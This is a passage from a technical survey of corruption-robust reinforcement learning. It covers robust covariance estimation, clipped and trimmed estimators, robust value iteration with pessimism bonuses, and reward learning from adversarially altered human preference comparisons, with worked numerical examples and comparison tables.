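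Additive bounds usually scale with the largest variance, as in the classical bound for clean data that *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) quotes. They are therefore weakest in low-variance directions, where accuracy matters most for a critic.

A covariance matrix is the mean of φφᵀ, so a robust method for means can estimate it. *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (2020) describes this reduction. The spread of the products φφᵀ depends on the unknown covariance, so the algorithm computes a rough estimate and uses it to get a better one. For Gaussian features, the best possible error is of order ε + d/√N.

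Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, drop the Gaussian assumption and look for pairs of similar outliers. Their algorithm splits the data in half and measures each half using the covariance of the other. It first removes points that are extremely long on this scale, then marks pairs with a large inner product as suspects. If the suspects contribute little to the covariance in every direction, the algorithm returns the covariance of the remaining points. Otherwise, it finds the direction in which the suspects contribute most, randomly removes some of them, favoring those that extend furthest along it, and repeats.

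This works because a fraction ε of the points can dominate the variance in some direction only if many of them extend about 1/√ε along it. Enough of these points then have inner products of order 1/ε with one another, whereas two clean points in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about √d. With 100 features, these values are 100 and 10 at ε = 0.01, but both are 10 at ε = 0.1, where the method fails completely. The method requires ε to be well below 1/√d, or below about d^(−1/2−1/k) if the features have only k bounded moments. Within that range, it needs roughly on the order of d samples, whereas earlier polynomial-time methods needed about εd². For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,000 samples instead of 10,000.

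Sum-of-squares estimators tolerate more corruption and give smaller errors, but only when the features' moment bounds have short sum-of-squares proofs. A 2025 result established such proofs for all sub-Gaussian distributions. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, 2026) extends them to distributions whose log-density is concave, including exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. The resulting covariance estimator has a relative error of order m²ε^(1−2/m) for any even m ≥ 4, with no dependence on d. Earlier certificates for moments above the fourth were weaker by a factor that grew with log d.

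| Method | Clean features | Error | Corruption tolerated | Samples and running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Finite fourth moment | Additive | Depends on the clipping level | One pass over the data per level |
| Reduction to a robust mean | Gaussian | Relative, about ε at best | Small constant | About d²/ε² samples; nearly the time of a matrix multiplication |
| Paired outliers (Duchi and colleagues) | Sub-Gaussian, or k ≥ 4 moments | Relative, at most 1/2 | Below about 1/√d, or less with k moments | About d samples; roughly (N + d)³ time |
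| Sum of squares (Storozhenko) | Log-concave | Relative, m²ε^(1−2/m) | Small constant | (md/ε)^(Cm) samples; (Nd)^poly(m) time |

These guarantees are close to what the regression rates require. The estimator of Duchi and colleagues leaves whitened variances between 2/3 and 2, which is within the range that Pensia and colleagues allow for their √ε rate. To reach ε^(1−1/k), the filter must detect excess variance of order ε^(1−2/k), and Storozhenko's estimator has that accuracy when m = k. But for m = 4, 20 features and ε = 0.0001, it needs about 4 × 10²³ samples even if the unknown constant C in the exponent is 1, so √ε is the realistic target for a dataset of ordinary size.

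Tabular features fit none of the theoretical classes well. They are discrete, so they are not log-concave, and their moment constants grow as state-action pairs become rarer. Their covariance is trivial to compute, since it just lists each pair's share of the data. An adversary can change any share by ε, so under every method the relative error at a pair with share p can be ε/p.

### When corruption exceeds the weakest direction

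With norm-bounded features, whitening can break down once ε exceeds the smallest eigenvalue ξ. If recharging a low battery makes up 3 per cent of the robot's records and ε = 0.05, an adversary can overwrite all of those records, which leaves an estimated variance of zero, so whitening divides by zero. The adversary can instead add false records of the same action until they outnumber the genuine ones. False and genuine records of one state-action pair have identical features, so a filter on features gives them identical scores. The records can be distinguished only by their targets, most of which are now false.

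Many records can carry information about a direction even when its eigenvalue is small. If a feature is Gaussian with variance 0.0001, nearly every record carries information about its weight, and 1 per cent corruption cannot erase that. The fourth-moment ratio C² from the hypercontractivity condition limits how few records can carry the information. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of records with a non-zero feature in a given direction is at least 1/C². A ratio of 3 guarantees at least a third of the records, while a ratio of 100 allows as few as 1 per cent.

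It therefore helps to compare the estimated eigenvalues with ε before whitening, and to count the records that contribute to each weak direction. If a direction fails this check, the data are not enough to estimate its weight. Adding a multiple of ε to every eigenvalue prevents whitening from stretching such directions. The pessimism bonus in the next section uses the same technique.

### Clipping targets and trimmed means

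Truncation limits the size of each number directly, without estimating a covariance matrix. The simplest form clips every regression target to the range of attainable values, which narrows towards the end of an episode. In a ten-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest attainable target falls from 10 at the first step to 1 at the last. If 20 per cent of a state-action pair's last-step records are corrupted, clipping at 1 limits the bias to at most 0.2, whereas clipping at 10 for every step would allow a bias of up to 2.

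Fitted values can be clipped too, and Nika and colleagues clip theirs to a range proportional to the number of steps left. Clipping an estimate to a range that contains the true value never increases its error.

When the range is unknown, the cutoffs have to come from the data. Maity and Mitra use a version of the trimmed mean that moves extreme values to the cutoffs instead of deleting them. They split a pair's observations into two halves, take a lower and an upper quantile of the first half as cutoffs, and average the second half after clipping it to those cutoffs. For observations with standard deviation σ, the error is of order σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/M)), where M is the number of observations and δ is the permitted probability of failure. When the range is known and has width R, clipping to it gives an error of order R(ε + √(log(1/δ)/M)).

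With unlimited data and equal constants, using the known range is better if R is less than σ/√ε, which is ten standard deviations when ε = 0.01. Maity and Mitra store the rewards and next-state values of each pair in separate lists, so a different method can be used for each list. Next-state values have a known range if the critic is bounded, but rewards may be unbounded.

The constants in the theory are too conservative for small datasets. For ε = 0.01 and a 5 per cent failure probability, the quantile formula places the lower cutoff above the upper one unless a state-action pair has more than about 2,000 observations. Even with unlimited data, it clips 12 per cent of the observations at each end. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, both cutoffs are 0 and the estimated mean is 0 instead of 1. Clipping to the known range from 0 to 10 would limit the bias from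 corruption to 0.1.

### The trade between bias and influence

One calculation covers the choice of threshold for non-negative targets and for feature norms. Let X be a clean non-negative quantity, and suppose we clip every recorded value at τ and take the average. A fraction ε of false values can then shift the average by at most ετ. Clipping also removes E[(X − τ)₊] from the clean mean, where (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. The total error with unlimited data is therefore at most

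ετ + E[(X − τ)₊]

Raising τ increases the first term at rate ε and reduces the second at rate P(X > τ). The bound is smallest when P(X > τ) = ε, so the best threshold clips about as many clean records as there are corrupted ones.

If we know only that E[X²] = s², the inequality (X − τ)₊ ≤ X²/(4τ) bounds the total error by ετ + s²/(4τ). This bound is smallest at τ = s/(2√ε), where it equals s√ε. For ε = 0.01, the threshold is 5s and the error is at most 0.1s. The √ε rate of the trimmed mean follows from balancing bias against influence. A known finite range gives a better rate because setting the threshold at its upper end causes no bias.

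For feature norms, clipping replaces φ with min(1, τ/‖φ‖)φ. Estimating a covariance means averaging squares, so here X is the squared norm, and τ² takes the place of τ. He and Yan (2026), in *Cross-Fitted Clipped Covariance Estimation with a Data-Driven Tail-Energy Criterion*, give the exact bias of the clipped covariance:

Σ − Σ_τ = E[(1 − min(1, τ²/‖φ‖²)) φφᵀ]

where Σ_τ is the mean of the clipped products. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so clipping can only lower a variance. Its largest eigenvalue is at most its trace, E[(‖φ‖² − τ²)₊]. False records add an error of at most ετ², and the best threshold again leaves about a fraction ε of the clean norms above it.

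He and Yan choose the threshold without knowing ε. They use one half of the data to find the radius that a given share of the norms exceeds, compute the clipped covariance on the other half, and swap the halves. They repeat this for shares of 30 per cent, 15 per cent and so on. For each share, they add a bound on the random fluctuation to an estimate of the squared norm that clipping removed, and select the share with the smallest sum. The guarantee requires independent clean data with a finite fourth moment, the same moment condition that *Robust Estimation of Covariance Matrices* (2022) places on heavy-tailed data.

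The rule performed well on both clean and contaminated benchmarks, but outliers can distort its estimate of the squared norm that clipping removes. It computes this estimate by averaging within blocks and taking the 85 per cent quantile of the averages. With 1,000 records and 95 per cent confidence, each half of the data has 29 blocks of about 17 records. If a random 5 per cent of the records are outliers, about 58 per cent of the blocks contain at least one. The rule may then clip too little, as if the outliers were part of a genuine heavy tail. At 0.5 per cent, only about 8 per cent of the blocks contain an outlier, and the quantile is mostly unaffected.

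### Clipping features in a regression

In a regression, clipping a feature without adjusting its target causes another bias. Suppose the last of the 100 points is a genuine record at (1, 1) instead of a false one. Clipping its feature to 0.2 turns it into (0.2, 1), and least squares gives a slope of 1.16. Multiplying the target by the same factor gives (0.2, 0.2), and the slope stays at 1. Scaling both gives the record less weight, which causes no bias as long as the noise has mean zero at every state-action pair. It also limits the damage from the false point at (10, −10), which becomes (0.2, −0.2) and lowers the least-squares slope only to 0.92. However, genuine records of rare actions also lose influence, so the estimates for those actions become noisier.

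Clipping works better after whitening. Suppose most records have a feature vector close to (1, 0), with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in the second coordinate. A false record at (0, 1) has a norm of 1, about the same as the others, so no norm threshold can separate it from them. In whitened coordinates, its second feature is 100. If 1 per cent of the records are like this, they multiply the variance in that direction by about 100.

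Whitening also shows when filtering is worthwhile. A feature vector of norm at most 1 has a whitened length of at most 1/√ξ, so false records exert a total pull of at most ετ/√ξ on a Huber fit, where τ is the threshold of the loss. A filter that leaves an excess variance of about 1 limits the pull to √ε·τ. With ε = 0.001 and ξ = 0.01, these limits are 0.01τ and 0.03τ, so the filter adds little. With ε = 0.01 and ξ = 0.0001, they are τ and 0.1τ, and filtering helps a lot if the information about each direction is spread over many records. For a tabular critic or one with similarly concentrated features, whitening and a robust loss are enough while ε is below ξ. Above that level, the filter cannot restore the information that the adversary erased.

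### Recognising a bad threshold

Plotting the estimate against the threshold τ shows whether a chosen threshold is reasonable. For a clipped average of non-negative numbers, the slope of this curve at τ is the share of recorded values above τ. For example, 100 recorded rewards for one action might consist of 89 zeros, ten genuine rewards of 10 and one false reward of 1,000.

| Threshold τ | Estimated mean | Share of rewards above τ |
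|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 11.00 | 0% |

As τ increases, the estimate rises quickly up to τ = 10 and then 11 times more slowly. Above 10, clipping no longer removes genuine rewards and affects only the false one. If ε is about 0.01, the rule P(X > τ) = ε also gives a threshold of 10.

A threshold that is too low clips many more records than are expected to be corrupted. With the best threshold, a fraction of about 2ε of the recorded values should lie above it, half of them clean and half false. If ε is thought to be 0.01 and the threshold clips 11 per cent of the rewards, most of the clipped rewards must be genuine. The clipped records may also come mainly from one rare action or one kind of state, in which case the threshold is removing coverage as well as outliers. When the threshold is too high, deleting a single record can still change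 the estimate noticeably. Removing the false reward lowers the estimated mean from 11 to about 1 at τ = 1,000, but only from 1.10 to 1.01 at τ = 10.

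## Robust value iteration on a fixed dataset

Value iteration runs H regressions in sequence, and the targets of each include the previous regression's estimate, so making a single regression robust is not enough. Zhang and colleagues' offline algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration (R-LSVI), uses a robust regression oracle at every step. The oracle can be any of the regression methods described above, and a stronger oracle guarantee gives a stronger final bound.

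### The algorithm

The learner starts with N transitions, of which an adversary may have altered up to εN, and a pessimism bonus Γ_h(s, a) that is zero or positive. It then takes these steps:

1. Split the records at random into H equal subsets D_1, …, D_H, one for each time step.
2. Set V̂_{H+1} to zero and start at the last step, h = H.
3. For every record in D_h, compute the target y = r + V̂_{h+1}(s′).
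4. Run the robust regression oracle on the pairs (φ(s, a), y) to obtain weights ŵ_h.
5. Set Q̂_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s, a), and clip it to the range from 0 to H − h + 1.
6. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q̂_h, and let V̂_h(s) be that largest value.
7. Move back one step and return to step 3, until h = 1 is done.

The learned policy consists of H greedy rules, one for each time step. The clipping assumes that each expected reward is between 0 and 1, which limits the total expected reward from step h onward to H − h + 1. It applies only to the fitted values, so a false reward of a billion still enters the targets at full size, and only the oracle protects the fit against it.

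### Why the split is random

Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every time step, so any record can serve any of the H regressions. The adversary changes the data before the split, so it cannot target one subset. With 100,000 records, ε = 0.01 and H = 5, each subset of 20,000 contains 200 false records on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. Running the oracle with a corruption fraction of 0.012 is then sufficient, since it allows for 240 false records per subset. In small datasets, the fraction of false records varies more between subsets. With 1,000 records, each subset of 200 contains two false ones on average, but the chance that some subset contains five or more, a fraction of at least 0.025, is about one in six.

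If the environment changes from step to step, each record can only be used to estimate the step it came from. An adversary can then concentrate all its false transitions at a single step, where the corruption fraction can reach Hε. Nika and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at most a fraction ε of the records at each step are corrupted. An adversary who alters a fraction ε of whole trajectories always satisfies this assumption.

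Splitting also keeps the records used for the targets separate from those used to compute V̂_{h+1}. Under the linear MDP assumption, the expected target for a fixed V̂_{h+1} is φ(s, a)ᵀw*_h for some weights w*_h. The oracle's guarantee requires the clean targets to equal φ(s, a)ᵀw*_h plus independent, mean-zero noise. If V̂_{h+1} were computed from the same records, it would depend on their noise, and the errors in the targets would no longer average to zero.

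Splitting the data leaves each regression with only N/H records, which raises the sampling error by a factor of √H. The usual alternative is to reuse all the data and prove that the regression works for every value function the algorithm could produce, which adds a factor of about √d instead. With five steps and 100 features, these factors are 2.2 and 10. Zhang and colleagues say that the split is mainly for the proof and that practical implementations do not need it.

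The independence is exact for clean data. But a strong adversary has seen every record, so it can make the false records in one subset depend on the clean records in another. The proof does not treat this case separately.

### The error under uniform coverage

When the clean data have uniform coverage ξ, R-LSVI needs no bonus. Let β be the largest difference, over all steps and state-action pairs, between Q̂_h(s, a) and the exact Bellman backup of V̂_{h+1} at (s, a). Feature vectors have norm at most 1, so β is at most the parameter error ‖ŵ_h − w*_h‖. With unlimited data and constants set to one, the oracle bounds that error by (σ + H)ε/ξ, where σ is the scale of the reward noise.

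Over H steps, the critic's estimate can be at most Hβ below the comparison policy's true value and at most Hβ above the learned policy's true value. The learned policy's estimated value is at least as high as the comparison policy's, so the suboptimality gap is at most 2Hβ. This gives a corruption term of order (σ + H)Hε/ξ.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has one more factor of H:

suboptimality gap ≲ √((σ + H)²H³poly(d)/(ξ²N)) + (σ + H)H²ε/ξ

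The paper does not explain the extra factor in the corruption term. The factor comes from allowing for the case where all the false records fall into one subset, whose corruption fraction is then Hε. A random split makes that extremely unlikely in a large dataset.

The noise scale can also be bounded more tightly than σ + H. Zhang and colleagues show in their appendix that a random variable between 0 and H has a standard deviation of at most H/2, and clipping limits V̂_{h+1} to at most H − h. The noise scale at step h is therefore at most σ + (H − h)/2, which is much smaller than σ + H near the end of an episode.

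The table shows these versions for H = 5, d = 10, ξ = 0.1 and σ = 1, with all constants set to one. The largest possible value is 5, and ξ = 0.1 is the best coverage possible with ten features.

| Bound with unlimited data | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Published upper bound, (σ + H)H²ε/ξ | 1.5 | 15 |
| With false records spread evenly by the split, (σ + H)Hε/ξ | 0.3 | 3 |
| With the noise scale of each step as well | 0.1 | 1 |
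| Lower bound for any method, dHε | 0.05 | 0.5 |

At ε = 0.01 the published bound is vacuous, since no policy can lose more than 5. Much of the gap between it and the lower bound comes from loose steps in the derivation, although the factor of 2 and the oracle's own constants would add some of that gap back. The tighter versions still grow with H², while the lower bound grows with H.

These bounds are conservative even for clean data. With ordinary ridge regression as the oracle and no corruption, Zhang and colleagues obtain a gap of order H³d/(ξ√N). In the same example, this bound falls to 0.5 only after about 625 million records. The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√N, so it falls to the level of the corruption term when N is of order 1/ε², apart from factors of d and H. For ε = 0.001, that is about a million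 records times those factors, and collecting more reduces the total error little.

Without a bonus, the algorithm uses ε or ξ only if the chosen oracle does. Tran and colleagues adapt the same loop to problems where only a few features matter.

### Pessimism when the data cover only some policies

Without uniform coverage, the critic can be very inaccurate at state-action pairs that rarely appear in the data, and the maximum in step 6 favours pairs whose values are overestimated. The remedy is to subtract a bonus Γ_h(s, a) from the critic's estimate that is at least as large as the largest error possible at (s, a) given the data.

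If the bonus is large enough everywhere, Zhang and colleagues prove that

suboptimality gap ≤ 2 Σ_h E[Γ_h(s, a)]

where the expectation is over the pairs that the comparison policy visits at step h. Subtracting the bonus keeps the critic from promising more than the learned policy will earn. The only remaining loss comes from undervaluing the comparison policy, by at most twice the bonus at each pair on its path. Pairs that it never visits do not enter the bound, however badly the data cover them.

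Their bonus has the form

Γ_h(s, a) ≈ H√ε · √(φ(s, a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s, a))

Here Λ_h is the feature covariance of the data in D_h with about ε added to every eigenvalue. The square root on the right is the inverse-covariance norm of φ(s, a), which is large when few records have similar features. In the tabular case it is close to 1/√p for a pair with share p of the records, so the bonus is about H√(ε/p). For a pair with no records, only the added ε remains in Λ_h and the bonus is H√(ε/ε) = H. H is the largest possible value, so clipping sets the estimate to zero.

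In the warehouse robot example with H = 2, suppose an adversary takes the dataset that never shows a low battery being recharged and replaces 0.1 per cent of its records with false ones in which the robot recharges a low battery and earns 1. Every record of this state-action pair is then false, so no regression method can repair the estimate. Without a bonus, the critic's last-step estimates are 1 for recharging a low battery and 0.2 for working with one, so the robot recharges and earns nothing. If it starts charged and works first, it reaches this situation half of the time and loses 0.1 in reward on average. The bonus is about 1.41 for recharging and 0.14 for working, which changes the estimates to 0 and 0.06, so the robot works.

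The derivation of the bonus shows where ε enters. With unlimited data, the oracle guarantees that (ŵ_h − w*_h)ᵀΣ(ŵ_h − w*_h) is at most of order (σ + H)²ε. This says nothing about directions in which Σ is zero. The weights have norm at most H√d, however, so adding 2ε to each eigenvalue of Σ increases the left-hand side by at most order εH²d. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error at any pair by

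((σ + H) + 2H√d)√ε · √(φᵀ(Σ + 2εI)⁻¹φ)

The learner does not know Σ and must estimate it from the recorded features, some of which may be false. Replacing a fraction ε of feature vectors with norm at most 1 changes the covariance by at most ε in any direction, so adding ε to the recorded covariance in every direction compensates for the corruption. The learner needs ε both for this correction and for the factor √ε in the bonus. An upper bound on ε is enough, but it makes the bonus larger. The earlier two-action example shows why every method needs at least such a bound when coverage is partial.

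The remaining step is to average the bonus over the comparison policy's pairs. By the definition of the relative condition number κ, each of the d feature directions contributes at most about κ to the average of φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ, so the average norm is at most of order √(dκ). Combining the pieces gives a corruption term of order

((σ + H)H + H²√d) · √(dκε)

The bound holds simultaneously for every comparison policy with a finite κ, so with enough clean data, R-LSVI approaches the best policy that the data cover. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier results for pessimistic methods compared the learner only with the optimal policy and, for linear MDPs, required the data to have full coverage.

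The constants are large. For H = 5, d = 10, σ = 1, κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.001, the corruption term is about 13, far above the maximum value of 5. It drops below 5 only when ε is less than about 0.00014, or one record in 7,000. The complete bonus is also much larger than the simplified formula gives, because the √d term adds to its coefficient. In this example, the bonus is about 3.7 for a tabular pair with a tenth of the records. Anyone applying the method to real data will probably have to tune the coefficient, which gives up the formal guarantee.

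### Two bonuses compared

Zhang and colleagues compare their bonus with one that Lykouris and colleagues proposed in 2019 for online learning under corruption:

- The linear bonus of Lykouris and colleagues is Hε‖Λ⁻¹φ‖.
- The square-root bonus of Zhang and colleagues is H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Both are meant to cover the largest bias an adversary can cause. For ordinary least squares, if the adversary changes only the targets, each by at most B, this bias is exactly B/N times the sum of the εN largest values of |φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ| over the records i. In the tabular case it equals B times the smaller of ε/p and 1, because the adversary can at most falsify all of a pair's records. The table compares the three quantities for ε = 0.01 and B = H = 1, ignoring regularisation.

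| Share p of the records | Largest bias | Linear bonus | Square-root bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |

For a tabular critic with a known reward range, the linear bonus is exact when p is at least ε, and capping it at H corrects it for smaller p. The comparison policy visits a pair at most κ times as often as the data do, so each pair adds at most order κHε to the expected capped bonus. Summing over d pairs and H steps gives a gap of order dκH²ε, which improves the rate to linear in ε. With the numbers used above, that is 0.375 instead of 13. Partial coverage alone therefore does not force the √ε rate, and the difficulty arises with critics whose features overlap.

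Zhang and colleagues tested both bonuses on such features in the simulation described earlier, with a million records, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. The three features followed a truncated Gaussian distribution, and the variance of one shrank from 1 towards zero. With good coverage, the linear bonus was just above the largest bias, while the square-root bonus was looser. As that variance shrank, the linear bonus rose rapidly, but the square-root bonus and the largest bias stayed bounded.

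If we ignore the truncation, we can calculate directly that the linear bonus averages about 0.016 when all three variances are 1 and about 0.8 when the smallest is 0.0001. The square-root bonus averages about 0.16 in both cases. The linear bonus eventually levels off at HNε/λ, where λ is the regularisation constant. This ceiling is 10,000 in the simulation and rises with the size of the dataset, so collecting more data can make the bonus worse.

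Each bonus is loose because it covers a worst case that the features usually rule out. The linear bonus covers the case where the corrupted records have full-length features in the direction where they do the most harm. In a low-variance direction, nearly all recorded features are short, so changing their targets has much less effect than in that case. The square-root bonus covers the case where the corrupted records carry all the variance in that direction. This can happen when a single rare action provides the only information about the direction, but not when the variance is spread across many records. With Gaussian features, the most influential 1 per cent of records carry only about 8 per cent of the variance, and the square-root bonus is about 3.5 times the largest bias for B = H. At ε = 0.0001 the ratio is about 24, because the largest bias shrinks almost in proportion to ε while the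 bonus shrinks in proportion to √ε.

The square-root bonus also helps in the online setting, for which Lykouris and colleagues designed their original bonus. According to Zhang and colleagues, substituting the square-root bonus in linear MDPs raises the fraction of T episodes that can be corrupted from T^(−3/4) to T^(−1/2) for Lykouris and colleagues' method. For 10,000 episodes, the method would tolerate 100 corrupted episodes instead of 10.

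### Rewards learned from corrupted preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models, first estimates a reward function from people's preferences between trajectories and then optimises a policy for it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies this process when an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the comparisons. The adversary may flip the preference, change the trajectories or both.

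They assume that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₀ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₀))))

where r(τ) is the total reward of a trajectory. With rewards linear in the features, estimating the reward weights θ is a logistic regression on the feature difference between the two trajectories.

Under uniform coverage, the method splits the data into three parts. It estimates θ from the first two, using the steps described earlier for several agents: robust covariance estimation, whitening, filtering and a trimmed maximum-likelihood fit. It then assigns each transition in the third part the estimated reward φ(s, a)ᵀθ̂_h and runs R-LSVI on that part.

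A false preference cannot be as extreme as a false reward, because it is only a choice between two options. The value fit also computes every reward from the features, so no record can contain an arbitrarily large reward. False states and actions can still corrupt both stages. The suboptimality gap is at most the error of R-LSVI plus 2√(Hd) times the error in the reward weights.

Mandal and colleagues bound the error in the reward weights by order

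(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

where L limits the length of a trajectory's feature vector, δ is the permitted probability of failure and ξ measures the coverage of the feature differences. They abbreviate the dependence on ε as ε^(1−o(1)), which means a rate that approaches ε as ε shrinks. The abbreviation hides a sizeable factor. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the term exp(√log(1/(2δε))) is about 21.

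The factor exp(2L) comes from the shape of the preference curve. When two trajectories have equal rewards, a small change in the reward difference noticeably changes the probability of preferring each one. When one trajectory is better by 10, people prefer it with probability 0.99995, and this would be almost the same at a difference of 9 or 12. Such comparisons therefore provide little information about the size of the rewards. The proof measures this effect by the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is p(1 − p) for a preference probability p. The curvature falls from 0.25 at a difference of zero to about 0.0066 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Dividing by the smallest curvature produces the exponential factor.

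How quickly the factor grows with the horizon depends on L. Mandal and colleagues concatenate the features of the H steps, which gives L ≤ √H. But their proof also uses L as a bound on reward differences, which can reach H when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so it is safer to assume that the exponent is proportional to H. The exponent is also linear in H in Nika and colleagues' theorem for n agents, which contains exp(H + √log(n/(2δε))). The summary tables in both papers omit the exponential factor.

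For one agent with H = 5, d = 10, ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and coverage of 0.1, the reward part of Nika and colleagues' bound is about 150 with constants set to one, while the maximum value is 5. To bring the bound below 5, ε would have to be less than about 0.00002, or one corrupted comparison in 50,000. Asking people to compare short segments or trajectories of similar quality could partly remedy this, because the curvature stays above 0.19 if no reward difference exceeds 1. The pairs must still differ in every feature direction, or coverage will be too low.

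With partial coverage, a good fit to the preferences no longer guarantees accurate reward weights. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every θ whose average log-likelihood on the recorded data is within a set margin of the trimmed fit's. The margin is about 6εH√d plus a term that vanishes as data accumulate. They then find the θ in this set for which the best achievable policy improves least on a reference policy, and optimise a policy for that θ. They need the reference policy because preferences determine only differences in reward. In a linear MDP, finding this θ is a convex problem, so the learner can solve it by repeatedly adjusting θ to reduce the best policy's improvement over the reference.

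R-LSVI returns a policy and an estimated value but no slope, which makes the downhill direction harder to find. Mandal and colleagues estimate the slope by perturbing θ at random and rerunning the value fit. If each value is wrong by up to f, dividing the difference between two values by a step of size μ gives an error of order f/μ. A larger μ reduces this error but smooths out the function, and the best choice of μ leaves an error of order √f. Since f is of order √ε for R-LSVI under partial coverage, the final error is of order ε^(1/4). The method needs on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs, or about 10¹² for H = 5, d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

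A different value-learning method restores the √ε rate. The slope of the optimal value with respect to θ is the average feature vector that the optimal policy encounters. Mandal and colleagues build a method that estimates this vector directly. It writes the decision problem as a linear program, searches for a saddle point by gradient steps, and uses robust means and covariances to compute each gradient from corrupted data. This requires only about 1/ε runs. It also requires another coverage condition, a limit on

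E[φ]ᵀ Σ⁻² E[φ]

where E[φ] is the average feature vector under the comparison policy. For a tabular critic with the ordinary feature covariance, this quantity is the sum of the squared ratios between how often the policy visits each pair and how often the data contain it. If a policy visits 50 pairs exactly as often as the data do, κ is 1 but this sum is 50. The two conditions are not directly comparable in general.

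The partial-coverage bounds that use κ also depend exponentially on H, the largest possible reward difference, because they include a constant equal to the largest slope of the inverse preference curve. The slope at preference probability p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the constant is about 150 when H = 5.

Nika and colleagues extend the approach to several agents, each with its own rewards and preferences. They measure error by the Nash gap, the total amount that agents could gain if each changed its policy while the others kept theirs. For every agent and joint policy, the method runs two robust value fits. One gives a low estimate of what the agent earns under the joint policy, and the other gives a high estimate of what it could earn by deviating. The method returns the joint policy with the smallest total difference between the two estimates. Without uniform coverage, the data must cover one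 Nash equilibrium and every single-agent deviation from it. In this case, the value fits use the square-root bonus with the same corrected covariance as R-LSVI.

| Source of rewards | Coverage | Rate in ε | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded (Zhang and colleagues) | Uniform | ε | One run of R-LSVI |
| Recorded (Zhang and colleagues) | Finite κ | √ε | One run of R-LSVI |
| Preferences, one agent (Mandal and colleagues) | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | One run of R-LSVI |
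| Preferences, one agent (Mandal and colleagues) | Finite κ | ε^(1/4) | About H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of R-LSVI |
| Preferences, one agent (Mandal and colleagues) | Bounded E[φ]ᵀΣ⁻²E[φ] | √ε | About 1/ε runs of the saddle-point method |
| Preferences, several agents (Nika and colleagues) | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | Search over all joint policies |
| Preferences, several agents (Nika and colleagues) | One equilibrium and single deviations | √ε | Search over all joint policies |

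Searching over all joint policies is intractable, so Nika and colleagues also give a version for coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. This version keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly slower than polynomial. They leave open whether the √ε rate is unavoidable under weaker coverage, since the known lower bounds are linear in ε. Empirical evidence is limited. Mandal and colleagues describe their simulations in a large gridworld with linear rewards as preliminary and leave tests on language-model fine-tuning to future work.

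## Robust critics in actor-critic and policy-gradient methods

Robust value iteration fits one critic per time step and takes a maximum over its values, so an error in one fit passes to every earlier step. Actor-critic methods change the policy gradually over many rounds and fit a new critic in each, so one bad fit does less harm. On fixed datasets, the learner can also apply pessimism more narrowly.

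### Natural policy gradient as repeated regression

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the action probabilities instead of the change in θ. For a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(θᵀφ(s, a)), a step reduces to a least-squares fit. In their policy-gradient work, Zhang and colleagues use this version for discounted problems:

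1. Draw a state and action from a reset distribution ν and follow the current policy. At each step, stop with probability 1 − γ and record the current pair (s, a).
2. Continue from (s, a) under the same policy, again stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step, and add up the rewards. The total is the regression target.
3. Do this for M episodes, and fit weights ŵ of length at most W by least squares.
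4. Replace θ with θ + ηŵ, where η is the step size, and return to step 1.

After T rounds, the learner returns a uniform mixture of its T policies. The run in step 2 collects its t-th future reward with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards equals the discounted value. The targets do not include V̂, so an error in one critic cannot enter the next critic's targets.

The update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηφ(s, a)ᵀŵ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the critic values two actions at 1.6 and 1, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and η = 0.5. One update raises the higher-valued action's probability to 0.57, and ten identical updates raise it to 0.95.

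### The regret lemma

Let e_t be the expected mean squared prediction error of the critic in round t, averaged over the kind of pairs that the round collects. Let A be the number of actions, V* the value of the best policy and V_t the value of the policy in round t. If every policy's Q-function is linear with weights of length at most W, and η = √(2 log A/(W²T)), then

(1/T) Σ_t E[V* − V_t] ≤ (W/(1 − γ)) √(2 log A/T) + (1/T) Σ_t √(4Aκe_t/(1 − γ)³)

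Even-Dar and colleagues first proved a result of this kind in 2009, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) extended it to the natural policy gradient. The relative condition number κ here compares ν with the distribution obtained by taking the states that the best policy visits and choosing actions uniformly at random.

The first term is the error from changing the policy gradually. In each state, the updates are a form of mirror descent, an online-learning method whose average loss relative to the best fixed action shrinks as 1/√T for any bounded sequence of values.

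The second term is the cost of the critic's errors, and each of its factors comes from a change of distribution:

- Moving from ν to the best policy's states costs a factor of κ.
- Moving from a random action to a particular one costs a factor of A.
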